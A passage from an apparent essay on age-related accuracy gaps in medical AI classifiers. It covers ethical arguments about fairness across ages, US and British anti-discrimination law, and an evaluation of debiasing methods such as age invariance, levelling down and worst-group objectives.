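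Daniels also writes that his argument doesn't justify "piecemeal use of age criteria" by particular hospitals or doctors, because it applies only to a system that allocates care over people's whole lives. A hospital that buys a classifier that is less accurate for older patients is making a piecemeal choice, and nothing ensures that those patients received something in return when they were young. Daniels adds that if unjust arrangements elsewhere caused the shortage of resources, the argument may fail even for such a system.

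### Does everyone deserve a fair innings?

The fair innings argument also looks at whole lives, but it favours the young more directly. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes the underlying feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, perhaps 70 years. On this view, anyone who gets less "has been cheated", and anyone who gets more is "living on borrowed time". According to Mason and Towse (2008), in *The Ideas and Influence of Alan Williams*, Williams thought this gave health services egalitarian grounds for discriminating against older people when budgets are tight.

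The argument suits scarce treatments better than diagnosis. Two patients can't both have the same donated liver, but reading an 80-year-old's X-ray correctly takes nothing away from a 30-year-old. The argument therefore gives no reason to tolerate errors that a developer could correct without making anyone else worse off. Besides extending life, diagnosis can help doctors relieve pain, protect a patient's family from infection, or avoid a treatment that would do no good. A health service that wanted to give younger patients priority for an operation could say so and apply the rule after diagnosis. If it relied instead on a classifier that missed the disease in old people, it would ration their care without telling them.

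Improving a diagnosis can still use scarce resources, such as scanner time or the hours radiologists spend labelling images. Suppose a health service can pay for work that will find either 10 more cases in 40-year-olds or 12 more in 80-year-olds, and that each case found adds five years of life. The work for older patients would add 60 years instead of 50. A supporter of fair innings might still choose the 40-year-olds, because the 80-year-olds have already had their 70 years.

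Williams notes that the fair innings idea is about outcomes rather than processes or resources. On this view, errors matter only for their effect on people's lifetime health, so equal accuracy has no value in itself. Missing a fatal disease is then especially serious in young patients, so the high underdiagnosis rates that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found in patients under 20 would be more worrying than equally high rates in old patients.

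Hazra and colleagues (2018) challenge the idea that greater longevity unfairly burdens younger generations. It is also unclear how long a "fair innings", the span of life each person is due, should be. If that span rises with life expectancy, some patients who have had a fair innings by today's standard will not have had one by a later standard.

### A classifier that arrives too late

Gosseries distinguishes an age group, which is everyone of a certain age whenever they live, from a birth cohort, which is everyone born in the same period. A gap in accuracy between age groups evens out over people's whole lives only if successive cohorts face the same conditions at each age. They don't when medical software is new, because some people are already old when it arrives.

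In a hypothetical example, doctors without a classifier find 60% of cases at any age. They start using one when the earlier of two cohorts is already old and the later one is still young. Each cohort has 100 cases when young and 100 when old. The table compares three possible classifiers.

| Cases the classifier finds | Earlier cohort, cases found | Later cohort, cases found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
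| 90% in the young, 70% in the old | 60 + 70 = 130 | 90 + 70 = 160 | 30 |
| 80% at both ages | 60 + 80 = 140 | 80 + 80 = 160 | 20 |
| 70% in the young, 90% in the old | 60 + 90 = 150 | 70 + 90 = 160 | 10 |

The later cohort does equally well with all three classifiers. The earlier cohort does best with the one that is most accurate for old people, because people who are already old can benefit from a new classifier only if it works for old people. That classifier also leaves the smallest difference between the cohorts. Gosseries holds that someone who cares about whole lives should put equality between cohorts before equality between age groups. In this case, the whole-life argument is a reason to avoid poor accuracy in old age, even though it might seem to excuse it.

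Daniels considers a similar objection. Old people denied dialysis by an age limit might complain that they couldn't have had it when young either, because it hadn't been invented. He replies that every cohort goes without the newest life-extending treatments at one stage of life and has a better chance of getting them at the others. He concedes that this trade-off is worse when technology improves quickly, but argues that nobody can forecast technology well, so a lasting scheme has to tolerate some unfairness between cohorts.

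These replies don't fit most classifiers. The earlier cohort in the table got no extra benefit in its youth to make up for the 70% sensitivity it gets now. The developer also doesn't need to forecast anything, because it can measure the accuracy gap between age groups before selling the product.

### People who die young

Some people never reach old age. In the table, someone in the later cohort who dies at 50 has only the first stage of life, so her chance of a diagnosis is best with the classifier that is more accurate for the young and worst with the one that is more accurate for the old. Helping the cohort that is already old can therefore harm people who will die young, who are among the worst off over whole lives. Equal accuracy at both ages is a compromise between these two groups, though the whole-life argument does not require accuracy to be exactly equal.

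If a classifier misses a woman's cancer at 30, she may die before she reaches the age at which it is more accurate. The whole-life argument depends on her benefiting from that accuracy later, so it fails for the patients whom the error harms most.

An accuracy gap between ages can become a gap between rich and poor, because poorer people tend to die earlier and so have less time to benefit from a classifier that works best in old age. Gosseries argues more generally that one age rule can affect people in the same cohort very differently if their life expectancies differ.

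### Inequality between people at the same time

Even if conditions never changed and everyone lived to 90, some philosophers would object to treating one age group badly. Dennis McKerlie, in *Justice between the Young and the Old* (2013), argues that inequality between people living at the same time can matter even if it evens out over their lives. He imagines old people living miserably in a crowded retirement home, close to prosperous younger people who will one day move into the home themselves. Many people would find something wrong with this, even though everyone takes a turn.

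Gosseries discusses a related example where women hold all the political power and men all the paid jobs one year, then they swap the next. Nobody has to be worse off over a lifetime, but the arrangement still seems wrong, at least partly because it restricts people by sex for no good reason. Gosseries concludes that age rules also need a positive purpose, even if they treat people equally over their whole lives. Compulsory schooling has one, because people benefit from learning before they start work, and some retirement rules may share jobs more equally. A classifier's lower accuracy for some ages usually serves no such purpose.

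McKerlie's later view gives priority to people who are badly off at a particular time, rather than requiring equality at every moment. On this view, a very sick 85-year-old has a strong claim to a better diagnosis now, however good her earlier life was, and so does a very sick 30-year-old. The view supports improving accuracy for sick people who are badly off, but it doesn't require equal accuracy at every age.

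Critics of this approach can point out that at any moment some people are working while others are on holiday, which nobody thinks is unjust. The approach is more convincing when applied to serious hardship. Gosseries describes a similar position, that everyone should have enough to meet their basic needs at every point in life. This position would make age rules harder to defend in health care and housing than in higher education, because someone who was comfortable when young still needs treatment for pneumonia at 80.

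Juliana Bidadanure's *Justice Across Ages* (2021) adds an objection about status. She argues that people of different ages should be able to live together as equals, so a society shouldn't marginalize or demean an age group even if everyone eventually passes through it. Two classifiers could each miss 30% of pneumonia cases in people over 80 for different reasons. The first developer tried hard to do better, but old scars hid the disease. The second thought people over 80 weren't worth the expense of testing, so only that developer treated old people as less important.

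Here an age gap can raise the same moral problem as a racial one, since being written off for being old is no less insulting when other people will also grow old. But the accuracy figures for the two classifiers are identical, so to tell them apart an evaluator would need to know what each developer tried and why it stopped.

### Is age special because it predicts so much?

People also defend age rules by arguing that age is a good guide to things that are hard to observe. Gosseries agrees that it often is, especially for the very young and very old. In middle age, other differences between people usually matter more, so knowing that one patient is 35 and another is 45 is less informative.

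However, a reliable predictor can still be unacceptable. In a very racist society, race might predict people's skills well because some groups couldn't attend good schools. Gosseries concludes that we also have to ask why the predictor is reliable. The D-dimer rule is acceptable by this standard because D-dimer rises with age in people without clots. But if age predicts fewer recorded infections only because doctors test old people less, a classifier that relies on age perpetuates this neglect.

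Another difference is historical. In a 1976 case about compulsory retirement, the US Supreme Court held that old people had not experienced a "history of purposeful unequal treatment" like that of racial minorities. Gosseries doubts this, but adds that people don't inherit disadvantages from earlier generations of old people as they may from earlier members of an ethnic group.

This affects how far Lazar and Stone's principle protects old people. They can still qualify as a disadvantaged group because of how they are treated today, for example when they are left out of clinical studies. But they have a weaker claim to be given priority as a way of repairing wrongs done to earlier generations.

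### How US law treats age

Lawyers have debated for decades whether discrimination law should treat age differently from other grounds, as *The particularities of age discrimination before the ECJ and the ECtHR* (2025) notes. US and British law both permit the use of age more readily than the use of race.

In the United States, the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bans age discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which include most hospitals. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it in health care. Under the main exception, in the Code of Federal Regulations (1982), a hospital may use age if four conditions hold:

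1. Age stands in for some other characteristic.
2. The programme has to measure or estimate that characteristic in order to operate normally or to meet an aim set by statute.
3. Age is a reasonable way to estimate it.
4. Measuring it directly in each person is impractical.

The age-adjusted D-dimer cut-off would probably qualify. Age stands in for the D-dimer level a patient would have without a clot, which an emergency doctor can't measure directly. A breast clinic that used age to decide who has dense tissue would have more trouble meeting the fourth condition, because a mammogram already shows how dense the tissue is. Gosseries likewise argues that age limits in general lose their justification if someone has to assess each individual anyway. The government-wide rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (1979) require the hospital to prove that an exception applies.

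Hospitals have more freedom to give special benefits to old people or children. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards for Determining Age Discrimination* (1982) presume that these benefits are necessary. A hospital could rely on this presumption if it offered a CT scan to every patient over 80 whom its classifier had cleared.

A classifier can also be less accurate at some ages without using age. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exceptions to the rules against age discrimination* (1982) allow actions based on factors other than age, even if these affect ages unequally, but only if the factor has a "direct and substantial relationship" to the programme's normal operation or statutory aims. Shadows on the lung clearly have such a relationship to diagnosing pneumonia, but a mark left by a particular scanner, which a classifier might use as a shortcut, doesn't. Age is hard to separate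 from other factors in chest X-ray classifiers, because they can estimate it from the image.

### The US rule on decision support tools

A newer US rule applies directly to medical classifiers. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (2010) bans several kinds of discrimination in health programmes, including by age. The Department of Health and Human Services applied this ban to software in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Under 45 CFR 92.210, hospitals and other covered organizations must not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use age, race, sex or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk took effect in May 2025.

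The rule applies to tools that aren't automated, such as a D-dimer wall chart, as well as to neural networks. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), HHS intends the rule to be read broadly, covering screening, risk prediction and diagnosis.

A hospital's duty to look for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs, not their accuracy. An age-adjusted D-dimer cut-off uses age, so a hospital must identify it and consider the risk. An X-ray classifier that never receives a date of birth might fall outside this duty, even if it missed far more disease in old people. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the rule doesn't specify when lower accuracy amounts to discrimination. A hospital could also reduce its paperwork by going back to the fixed D-dimer cut-off, which would be worse for its older patients.

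The rule was still in force in July 2026. A federal court had struck down parts of the 2024 regulations concerning gender identity, but not 92.210. In a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), HHS confirmed that the remaining provisions still applied.

The following month, HHS made a larger change by ending liability for "disparate impact" under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. HHS will still treat statistical differences as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. The change applies only to Title VI, according to *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), an article from LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people.

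US law is usually more lenient about age discrimination than race discrimination, but HHS's rules still include a test for practices that unintentionally affect age groups unequally, while its Title VI rules no longer include one for race. On paper, an old patient may have better grounds than a Black patient for complaining to HHS about a classifier that is unintentionally less accurate for their group. This difference may not last, because a presidential order sets a policy of ending disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

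### How British law treats age

The Equality Act 2010, which covers Great Britain, applies to health services as well as jobs. Goosey, in a doctoral thesis on age discrimination, distinguishes direct discrimination (section 13 of the Act) from indirect discrimination (section 19). Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as age, race or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the organization can't justify it.

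Under direct discrimination law, a hospital can defend less favourable treatment because of age by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. It generally has no such defence for race or sex. With the age-adjusted D-dimer cut-off, an 80-year-old with a level of 700 doesn't get a scan that a 45-year-old with the same level would get. If the older patient called this less favourable treatment, the hospital could reply that the rule spares old patients needless scans and cite the ADJUST-PE study as evidence that it is safe.

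The hospital would also need to defend the ages and cut-offs it chose. The European Court of Justice has taken a similar approach under EU employment law. Gosseries reports that the court accepted age as a guide to pilots' physical abilities but questioned an age limit of 60 instead of 65.

If a classifier ignores age but works less well for old people, the complaint is more likely to be about indirect discrimination. The hospital can then try to justify its use as proportionate, and it could do the same if the classifier worked less well for women or for an ethnic minority. So British law treats age differently when a classifier uses it to a patient's disadvantage, but applies the same basic test to unintended gaps in accuracy by age, race and sex. A hospital that could cheaply have bought a more accurate classifier, or offered old patients a second test, would find its choice harder to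 justify under that test. (Separate rules cover medical devices and AI.)

Children have less protection because the Act's ban on age discrimination in services doesn't cover people under 18. If a hospital used a classifier built for adults on four-year-olds and got many false alarms, the parents could complain about poor care but couldn't bring an age discrimination claim under that part of the Act.

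## Which debiasing goals suit which cause?

Common goals for reducing an accuracy gap between age groups include equal error rates, a model that carries no information about age, and the best possible result for whichever group does worst. No single goal suits every cause of a gap, and a badly chosen one can leave patients of all ages worse off.

Petersen and colleagues list causes of unequal performance and ways to address them. The table adapts their list to age and, for each cause, adds a remedy that would fail.

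| Cause of the gap | What should help | What would fail, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Too few patients of some ages | More patients of those ages | Forcing error rates to be equal, because the model still hasn't learned the disease at those ages |
| Less accurate labels at some ages | Better labels, or a different target to predict | More data with the same labels, because the model learns the same mistakes more precisely |
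| Age used as a shortcut | Training data in which age doesn't predict the disease | Adding age as an input, because it makes the shortcut easier to use |
| Disease presents differently | Age as an input, age-specific thresholds or separate models | Age invariance, because patients of different ages need different rules |
| Irreducible error | A new measurement | More patients, because the existing measurement still can't separate sick from healthy |

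Many gaps have several causes, so a developer may need several remedies. Petersen and colleagues advise checking the labels and the choice of patients first, because bad labels can distort every later attempt to find the cause.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Collecting more patients helps most when a model is flexible enough to learn a separate rule for a small age group but has too few examples to learn it well. Simplifying the model can also help in that case. A model that is too simple to fit two age groups at once mostly fits the larger group, and adding old patients would improve its results for them partly at the expense of the young. In the blood marker example, where the best cut-off was 1.0 for the young and 0.6 for the old, more old patients would pull a shared cut-off down towards 0.6.

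Training on more patients from another group sometimes helps the group with lower accuracy more than training on more of its own patients. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, Petersen and colleagues raised the share of women in the training data without changing the total number of patients, and results improved slightly for both women and men. They suggest that this can happen when a disease looks similar in both groups but one group's data are noisier. The same may not hold for age, but a developer could easily test it by varying the mix of ages in the training data.

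When labels are biased, a classifier can have equal measured error rates across ages and still miss more cases in one age group. In the earlier pneumonia example, 400 younger and 400 older patients had the disease, but doctors recorded all of the younger cases and only 300 of the older ones. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the recorded cases in each group and none of the unrecorded ones. Its measured sensitivity is 80% for both groups, but it finds 320 of the younger patients' cases and only 240 of the older patients', so its true sensitivity is 80% for younger patients and 60% for older ones.

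When a performance gap comes from faulty labels, better labels can correct it. Petersen and colleagues cite a skin disease study in which Daneshjou and colleagues greatly reduced the differences in performance between skin colours by training further on images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. In other cases the developer has chosen the wrong thing to predict, and the remedy is a different target. A commercial program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined used past health care costs as a measure of patients' needs, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had less access to care.

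If the cause is a shortcut, the developer needs to break the link between the cue and the disease in the training data. Brown and colleagues did this for fluid around the lungs by matching the ages of sick and healthy patients. Including equal numbers of each age group isn't enough, because the old patients could still be sick more often than the young ones.

Another approach is to give the model more information about the disease itself. In *Fairer AI in ophthalmology via implicit fairness learning*, Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024) used 16,530 wide-angle photographs of the retina, labelled for 38 diseases and 67 visible signs. They trained a network to predict both, expecting that the signs would make it rely less on age and sex. They divided patients by age in four different ways, and their measure of disparity between age groups, averaged over the diseases, fell in all four. The largest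 fall was from 44.3% to 31.9% and the smallest from 14.8% to 12.4%.

Accuracy also rose. Mean average precision, which measures how well a program ranks images with a disease above those without it, went from 88.1% to 91.8% for women and from 86.8% to 90.8% for men. But some age groups did worse on particular diseases. For epiretinal membrane, a layer of scar tissue on the retina, the score for patients aged 31 to 40 fell from 56.7% to 50.3%. The results also don't show that a shortcut caused the original gap, since labels for the signs could help a model in other ways.

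When a disease presents differently at different ages, the model should usually be able to use age. An age-specific threshold is enough if the same measurement works at every age but its normal level changes, as with D-dimer. If the signs of the disease change with age, a developer may need separate models. But each model is then trained on fewer patients, so the one for older patients could be worse than a shared model. Including age as an input in a shared model is often a reasonable compromise.

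Reducing irreducible error requires new information, such as the second blood marker that closed the gap in the earlier example. Petersen and colleagues note that a hospital can save money by giving an extra test only to the patients most likely to benefit. With one marker, 56% of the old patients in that example have an estimated risk between 25% and 75%. These patients account for 76% of the mistakes, so testing only them would reach most of the patients whom the second marker could help. If no better test exists, developers can change what the model predicts or limit which patients doctors use it for.

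### Should a model be unable to tell a patient's age?

Age invariance means that a model's representation, the numbers it converts an image into before making a prediction, contains no information about age. Developers often pursue it through adversarial training, which uses a second output that estimates age, like the one in Brown and colleagues' shortcut test, to remove age information from the representation. They reason that a model can't discriminate by age if it has no information about age.

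*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) argues that demographic invariance is the wrong goal. Its simplest objection is that an invariant model must make mistakes when prevalence differs between age groups. If the representation has the same distribution at every age, so do the predictions, and the classifier must flag the same share of each group.

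Suppose a disease is perfectly visible on a scan, and 100 of 1,000 young patients and 300 of 1,000 old patients have it. A perfect classifier would flag exactly those patients. An invariant classifier must flag the same share of each group. If it flags 200 patients in each, it raises at least 100 false alarms among the young and misses at least 100 cases among the old. Flagging only 100 in each group can avoid the false alarms, but it misses at least 200 of the old patients who have the disease. Zhao and Gordon proved that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence, here 20 percentage points, whatever share the classifier flags.

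The problem gets worse when a program diagnoses many diseases at once. Each disease whose prevalence differs between groups gives a clue to a patient's group, so a long list of correct diagnoses can reveal the group even without the image. In simulations, Petersen and colleagues found that the group became easier to infer as the number of labels grew. A program therefore can't diagnose many age-related diseases accurately and also hide patients' ages.

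A weaker kind of invariance avoids the conflict with prevalence by requiring the representation to have the same distribution at every age among sick patients, and likewise among healthy patients. This guarantees equalized odds but generally rules out calibration by group when prevalence differs by age.

Even this weaker invariance can erase differences in severity. Suppose that 80% of sick young patients have mild disease and 20% have severe disease, while 40% of sick old patients have mild disease and 60% have severe disease. The model has to produce the same distribution for both groups, perhaps 60% mild and 40% severe. It would then represent a quarter of the mildly ill young patients as severe and a third of the severely ill old patients as mild. Those old patients would get the same risk scores as young patients who were much less ill.

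Differences in image quality cause the same problem. If something obscures the lungs more often in one age group than in another, a good model should be less confident in its predictions for that group, but invariance requires it to express the same range of confidence for both groups.

Giving two age groups the same distribution of predictions can also require the unequal treatment it is meant to prevent. If the groups really do have different mixes of disease, the only way to match the distributions is to treat some similar images differently according to the patient's age. In the severity example, a severe case in an old patient could be labeled "mild" while an identical image from a young patient was still labeled "severe".

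Many people want invariance to ensure that changing only a patient's age doesn't change the prediction. This condition applies to how the model treats an individual and doesn't require groups to have the same overall results. Petersen and colleagues consider it closer to the original concern, but hard to define for medical images. To imagine how an 80-year-old's chest X-ray would look at 40, someone has to decide whether to remove the thin bones, stiff arteries and old scars, some of which may matter to the diagnosis.

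These objections apply most strongly to making a model completely invariant to age. Adversarial training usually removes only some of the information about age, and the damage may be small if age has little to do with the disease. Yang and colleagues found that choosing models that encode less demographic information tended to give smaller gaps at new hospitals. So encoding less age information can be useful, but it isn't a good definition of fairness.

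Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, tested when removing such information helps. They used five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, with groups defined by characteristics such as age. When the test images came from the same source as the training images, adversarial training did not clearly improve accuracy for either group in any of the 11 combinations of collection and characteristic. This fits the result in Jones and Glocker's primer that removing useful age information worsens performance in those conditions.

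They then introduced faults into the training data for one group and tested the models on unaltered images. Removing group information helped the affected group when the fault was corrupted images and the model could easily distinguish the groups. It helped little when the fault was a difference in prevalence or wrong labels. When the groups were hard to distinguish, removing this information made results worse for both groups.

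In the successful case, the researchers artificially corrupted the training images but not the test images. The experiment therefore supports removing a difference that won't exist in practice, which is much closer to a shortcut than to a clinical difference. It doesn't support age invariance when disease presents differently across ages. Dense breast tissue, for example, will still be present when a hospital uses the classifier, so the model has to deal with it.

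### Levelling down

Requiring equal performance across groups can also make a classifier worse for the better-served group without improving it for the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods do this because they reward any reduction in the gap between groups, however the model achieves it.

In the blood marker example, the best cut-offs give a sensitivity of 84% in the young and 73% in the old. A developer could equalize sensitivity by raising the cut-off for young patients until their sensitivity also fell to 73%. The classifier would then miss about 116 more of every 1,000 sick young patients and find no more disease in the old. The young would have 78 fewer false alarms per 1,000 healthy patients. But if avoiding those false alarms were worth the extra missed cases, the higher cut-off would be better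 for the young whatever the results for old patients.

Equalized odds would be worse still, because it also requires specificity to match. One way to achieve it would be to reverse the classifier's answer for a random 17% of young patients. Sensitivity and specificity would both fall to 73%, adding about 116 missed cases per 1,000 sick young patients and 116 false alarms per 1,000 healthy ones, without benefiting anyone.

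Real methods don't usually scramble answers outright, but they often have a similar effect. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) added a training penalty that grew as the groups' predictions diverged. Some versions compared everyone in each group, and others compared only patients with the same outcome. Across 25 combinations of database, medical outcome and patient characteristic, the penalties worsened several measures of performance within nearly every group. Their effect on calibration and ranking between groups varied.

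Egalitarians can still oppose levelling down in medicine if they accept the luck egalitarians' reply that it is better in one respect but worse overall. Others value equality because it reflects how an institution treats people. On this view, a hospital shouldn't offer a service that works well for one group while neglecting another, even if withdrawing it would help nobody directly. This objection is stronger against a hospital that could serve both groups well but hasn't tried than against one that has done its best for the old. It also doesn't explain why the young should lose their diagnoses when the hospital could fund a second test for the old instead.

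A similar dispute about age arose during the COVID-19 pandemic. Savulescu and Cameron supported locking down only the elderly, partly because locking everyone down would be levelling down. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024) replies that egalitarians have good reasons to reject the claim that levelling down is simply wrong. But a government deliberately imposes the burden of a lockdown, so it makes some sense to ask everyone to share it. It is harder to see how an old woman whose pneumonia a classifier misses is treated any better if it misses a young woman's pneumonia too.

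Levelling down can have practical benefits when patients compete for scarce treatment. If a hospital has only ten treatment places and young patients fill them all because their cases are detected more reliably, detecting fewer of those cases would leave more places for older patients. But the hospital could share out the places directly without missing more diagnoses.

As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates that every group must reach. Suppose a hospital requires at least 80% sensitivity at every age. In the blood marker example, it would lower the cut-off for old patients and leave the one for young patients unchanged. The classifier would then find about 74 more of every 1,000 sick old patients, but it would also raise 86 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy ones. Someone still has to judge whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms, but that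 judgment concerns only what is good for old patients.

### Reducing the trend with age

In *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce age gaps without removing all information about age. Their two tasks were detecting an enlarged heart in MIMIC-CXR and fluid around the lungs in CheXpert.

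Early in training, they measured how far each prediction was from the label. If the model predicts a 70% risk, the error is 0.3 for a sick patient and 0.7 for a healthy one. The average error fell steadily with age among sick patients and rose steadily among healthy ones, so the model was more likely to miss disease in the young and to raise false alarms in the old.

Kurian and colleagues fitted a straight line to each trend:

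error ≈ α + β × age

The slope β is calculated separately for sick and healthy patients. Training includes a penalty that grows with β², which pushes the model toward flatter lines for both groups. Patients far from the general trend count for less, and the penalty is weaker when a batch of training images covers a narrow range of ages. The penalty acts only on straight lines, so the model can still use more complicated relationships between age and disease.

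The researchers tested the method on patients with the original mix of ages and on two altered mixes with younger training patients and older test patients. The table shows the average change in odds per decade of age, combining the trends in sensitivity and false alarms. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't.

| Training method | Enlarged heart, original mix | Enlarged heart, largest age shift | Fluid, original mix | Fluid, largest age shift |
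|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2% | 32.3% | 17.6% | 18.2% |
| Adversarial | 21.7% | 32.2% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Kurian and colleagues' method | 17.7% | 23.5% | 7.5% | 8.8% |

Averaged over all three mixes, the new method reduced the change per decade from 32.3% to 20.8% for an enlarged heart and from 17.9% to 7.8% for fluid. AUC fell by only 0.34 and 0.15 percentage points. Adversarial training worked reasonably well on the original mix, but its benefit almost disappeared under the largest age shift.

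Suppose 20% of healthy 50-year-olds get a false alarm. If the odds rise by 32.3% per decade, about 37% of healthy 80-year-olds would get one. If the odds rise by 20.8%, about 31% would. That is a useful improvement, but healthy 80-year-olds would still be much more likely than healthy 50-year-olds to get a false alarm.

The method also reduced differences across ages more for missed disease than for false alarms. For an enlarged heart, with the original mix of ages, the age trend in sensitivity fell by nearly two thirds, while the age trend in false alarms fell by only a third.

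### Does the method assume that the trend is wrong?

Even a correct model can show the straight-line trend that Kurian and colleagues describe as a sign that a model is using age as a spurious shortcut. Suppose a model knows only a patient's age, and correctly predicts a risk of 10% for the young and 30% for the old. Its error for sick patients is 0.9 in the young and 0.7 in the old, and its error for healthy patients is 0.1 in the young and 0.3 in the old. Kurian and colleagues found trends in the same directions. Removing both trends would require the model to predict the same risk at both ages, which would be wrong for at least one group.

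The method removes whatever rises or falls steadily with age, without checking whether the trend is spurious in the X-ray data. This is questionable because the risk of many diseases does rise steadily with age, so the straight-line part of the relationship may be the most medically useful part. Like Brown and colleagues' measure, the method would also miss gaps that don't rise or fall steadily with age.

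The small drop in AUC suggests that the models didn't lose much useful information for ranking patients. AUC doesn't measure calibration, so the predicted risks may still have become less accurate. Kurian and colleagues did not report calibration by age, which would have been the most direct check.

Their test with different ages doesn't settle the question either. They selected patients by age alone, so a 70-year-old with a given X-ray was as likely to have the disease in the test data as in the training data. Any real effect of age therefore carried over, along with any bias in the labels. A better test would use labels from CT scans, or data in which age no longer predicts disease, which Brown and colleagues created by leaving out some patients.

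A hospital could still have a moral reason to want error rates that vary less with age. It might think, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued, that a sick young person shouldn't face a greater risk of a missed diagnosis just because the disease is rarer at her age. The method would then serve that moral goal, and it would matter less whether the trend is spurious. But the hospital should compare the method with lowering the threshold for young patients, which would find more of their disease without changing the risk estimates.

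### Adversarial training for diabetes prediction

Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* that a small test can easily mislead. They compared an adversarial neural network with logistic regression, a simpler method without debiasing, using records of 768 women of Pima Indian heritage. The main test set contained 154 women.

| Age group | Cases found by logistic regression | Cases found by the adversarial model |
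|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| 30 to 50 | 19 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| Over 50 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Sensitivity in the over-50s rose by 22 percentage points, but this reflects only two more women whose cases were found, and the model found one fewer case in the under-30s. The gap in sensitivity between the best and worst age groups grew from 10.0 to 21.5 points because the over-50s went from the lowest sensitivity to the highest.

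Yata and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other divisions of the data. Debiasing reduced the average gap from 32.8 to 30.3 points, a small change given that the gap's standard deviation across divisions was about 27 points. The gap shrank in three divisions, grew in one and stayed the same in one. Average sensitivity in the over-50s fell slightly, from 74.4% to 73.3%. This group already had the highest average sensitivity of the three before debiasing, so the main test set had been misleading about which group needed help.

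Other problems make it hard to attribute any effect to the debiasing. The two models had different designs, so a change could come from the neural network rather than from adversarial training. The researchers also used the test patients to choose how strongly to apply the debiasing. During that step, the network had a sensitivity of 64.8% with no debiasing and 63.0% at the strength they chose. However, the main results list the debiased model's sensitivity as 64.8%, which matches the earlier figure for no debiasing.

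The model hadn't become invariant to age either. The added output still identified a woman's age group 62% of the time in the main test set, compared with 47% for always guessing "under 30". Yata and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and conclude that a single division of the data isn't enough to judge fairness. With only nine cases in a group, any method could appear to succeed or fail by chance.

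### Goals that don't require equality

If accuracy can be equalised only by making the classifier worse for the better-served ages, a developer can still aim for accurate risk estimates at every age, the best result for the worst-served group, or a guarantee that no group does worse than it would with another available model. These goals can favour different classifiers. The table gives invented error rates for four classifiers.

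| Classifier | Error in the young | Error in the old |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 16% | 27% |
| Levelled-down model | 27% | 27% |
| Model weighted towards the old | 20% | 25% |
| Separate models for each age | 15% | 26% |

A developer who wanted equality would choose the levelled-down model. Under the worst-group objective, the developer would choose the model weighted towards older patients, because its highest error rate is 25%. A no-harm rule would exclude that model because it does worse for younger patients than the shared model. The rule would allow the separate models, which improve results for both groups.

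Calibration by group could be a goal for any of these classifiers. Developers can often achieve it by correcting the predicted risks separately for each age group, which doesn't make predictions worse for the other groups. An accurate correction requires reliable labels and enough patients in each age group. Calibration suits risk scores particularly well, because doctors use the stated risk to decide what to do.

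Pfohl and colleagues distinguish calibration from a similar condition, that a given score should mean the same risk in every group. A program would meet this second condition if patients with a stated risk of 20% really had a 30% risk at every age, but doctors would undertreat all of them. Developers should therefore check whether the stated risks are accurate, as well as whether they correspond to the same actual risk at every age.

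The worst-group objective, also called minimax fairness, minimizes the error rate of whichever group has the highest. Developers using it have a reason to improve results for that group and no reason to make the others worse. But it doesn't forbid levelling down. The shared and levelled-down models in the table both have a worst-group error rate of 27%, so they score equally on this objective. To prevent levelling down, developers need to add a rule against making one group worse when no other group gains.

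Irreducible error creates a harder problem. If disease is much more difficult to detect in the old, they will remain the worst-served group whatever the developer does. A model could then score better on the objective by, for example, lowering old patients' error from 27% to 26.9%, even if it raised young patients' error from 16% to 26%. Random label errors have a similar effect, because they make a group's measured error high even when the predictions are right. A developer can reduce this problem by comparing each group's result with the best anyone has achieved for that group, though that best result may itself be poor.

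The worst-group method that Kurian and colleagues tested on ten-year age bands also worked poorly when the mix of patients' ages changed. For an enlarged heart, the odds of error changed by 32.2% per decade of age after ordinary training and 21.3% with the worst-group method on the original mix. Under the largest age shift, the change was 32.3% after ordinary training and 35.9% with the worst-group method. These figures measure how the odds of error change with age, not the error in the worst group, so they don't show that the method failed at its own goal. They are still a poor sign for anyone hoping to reduce the gap between ages.

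*Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) proposed a no-harm goal for developers who train separate models for different groups. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes the goal's two conditions. "Rationality" means that a group does at least as well with its assigned model as with one model shared by everyone. "Envy-freeness" means that it does at least as well as it would with any other group's model.

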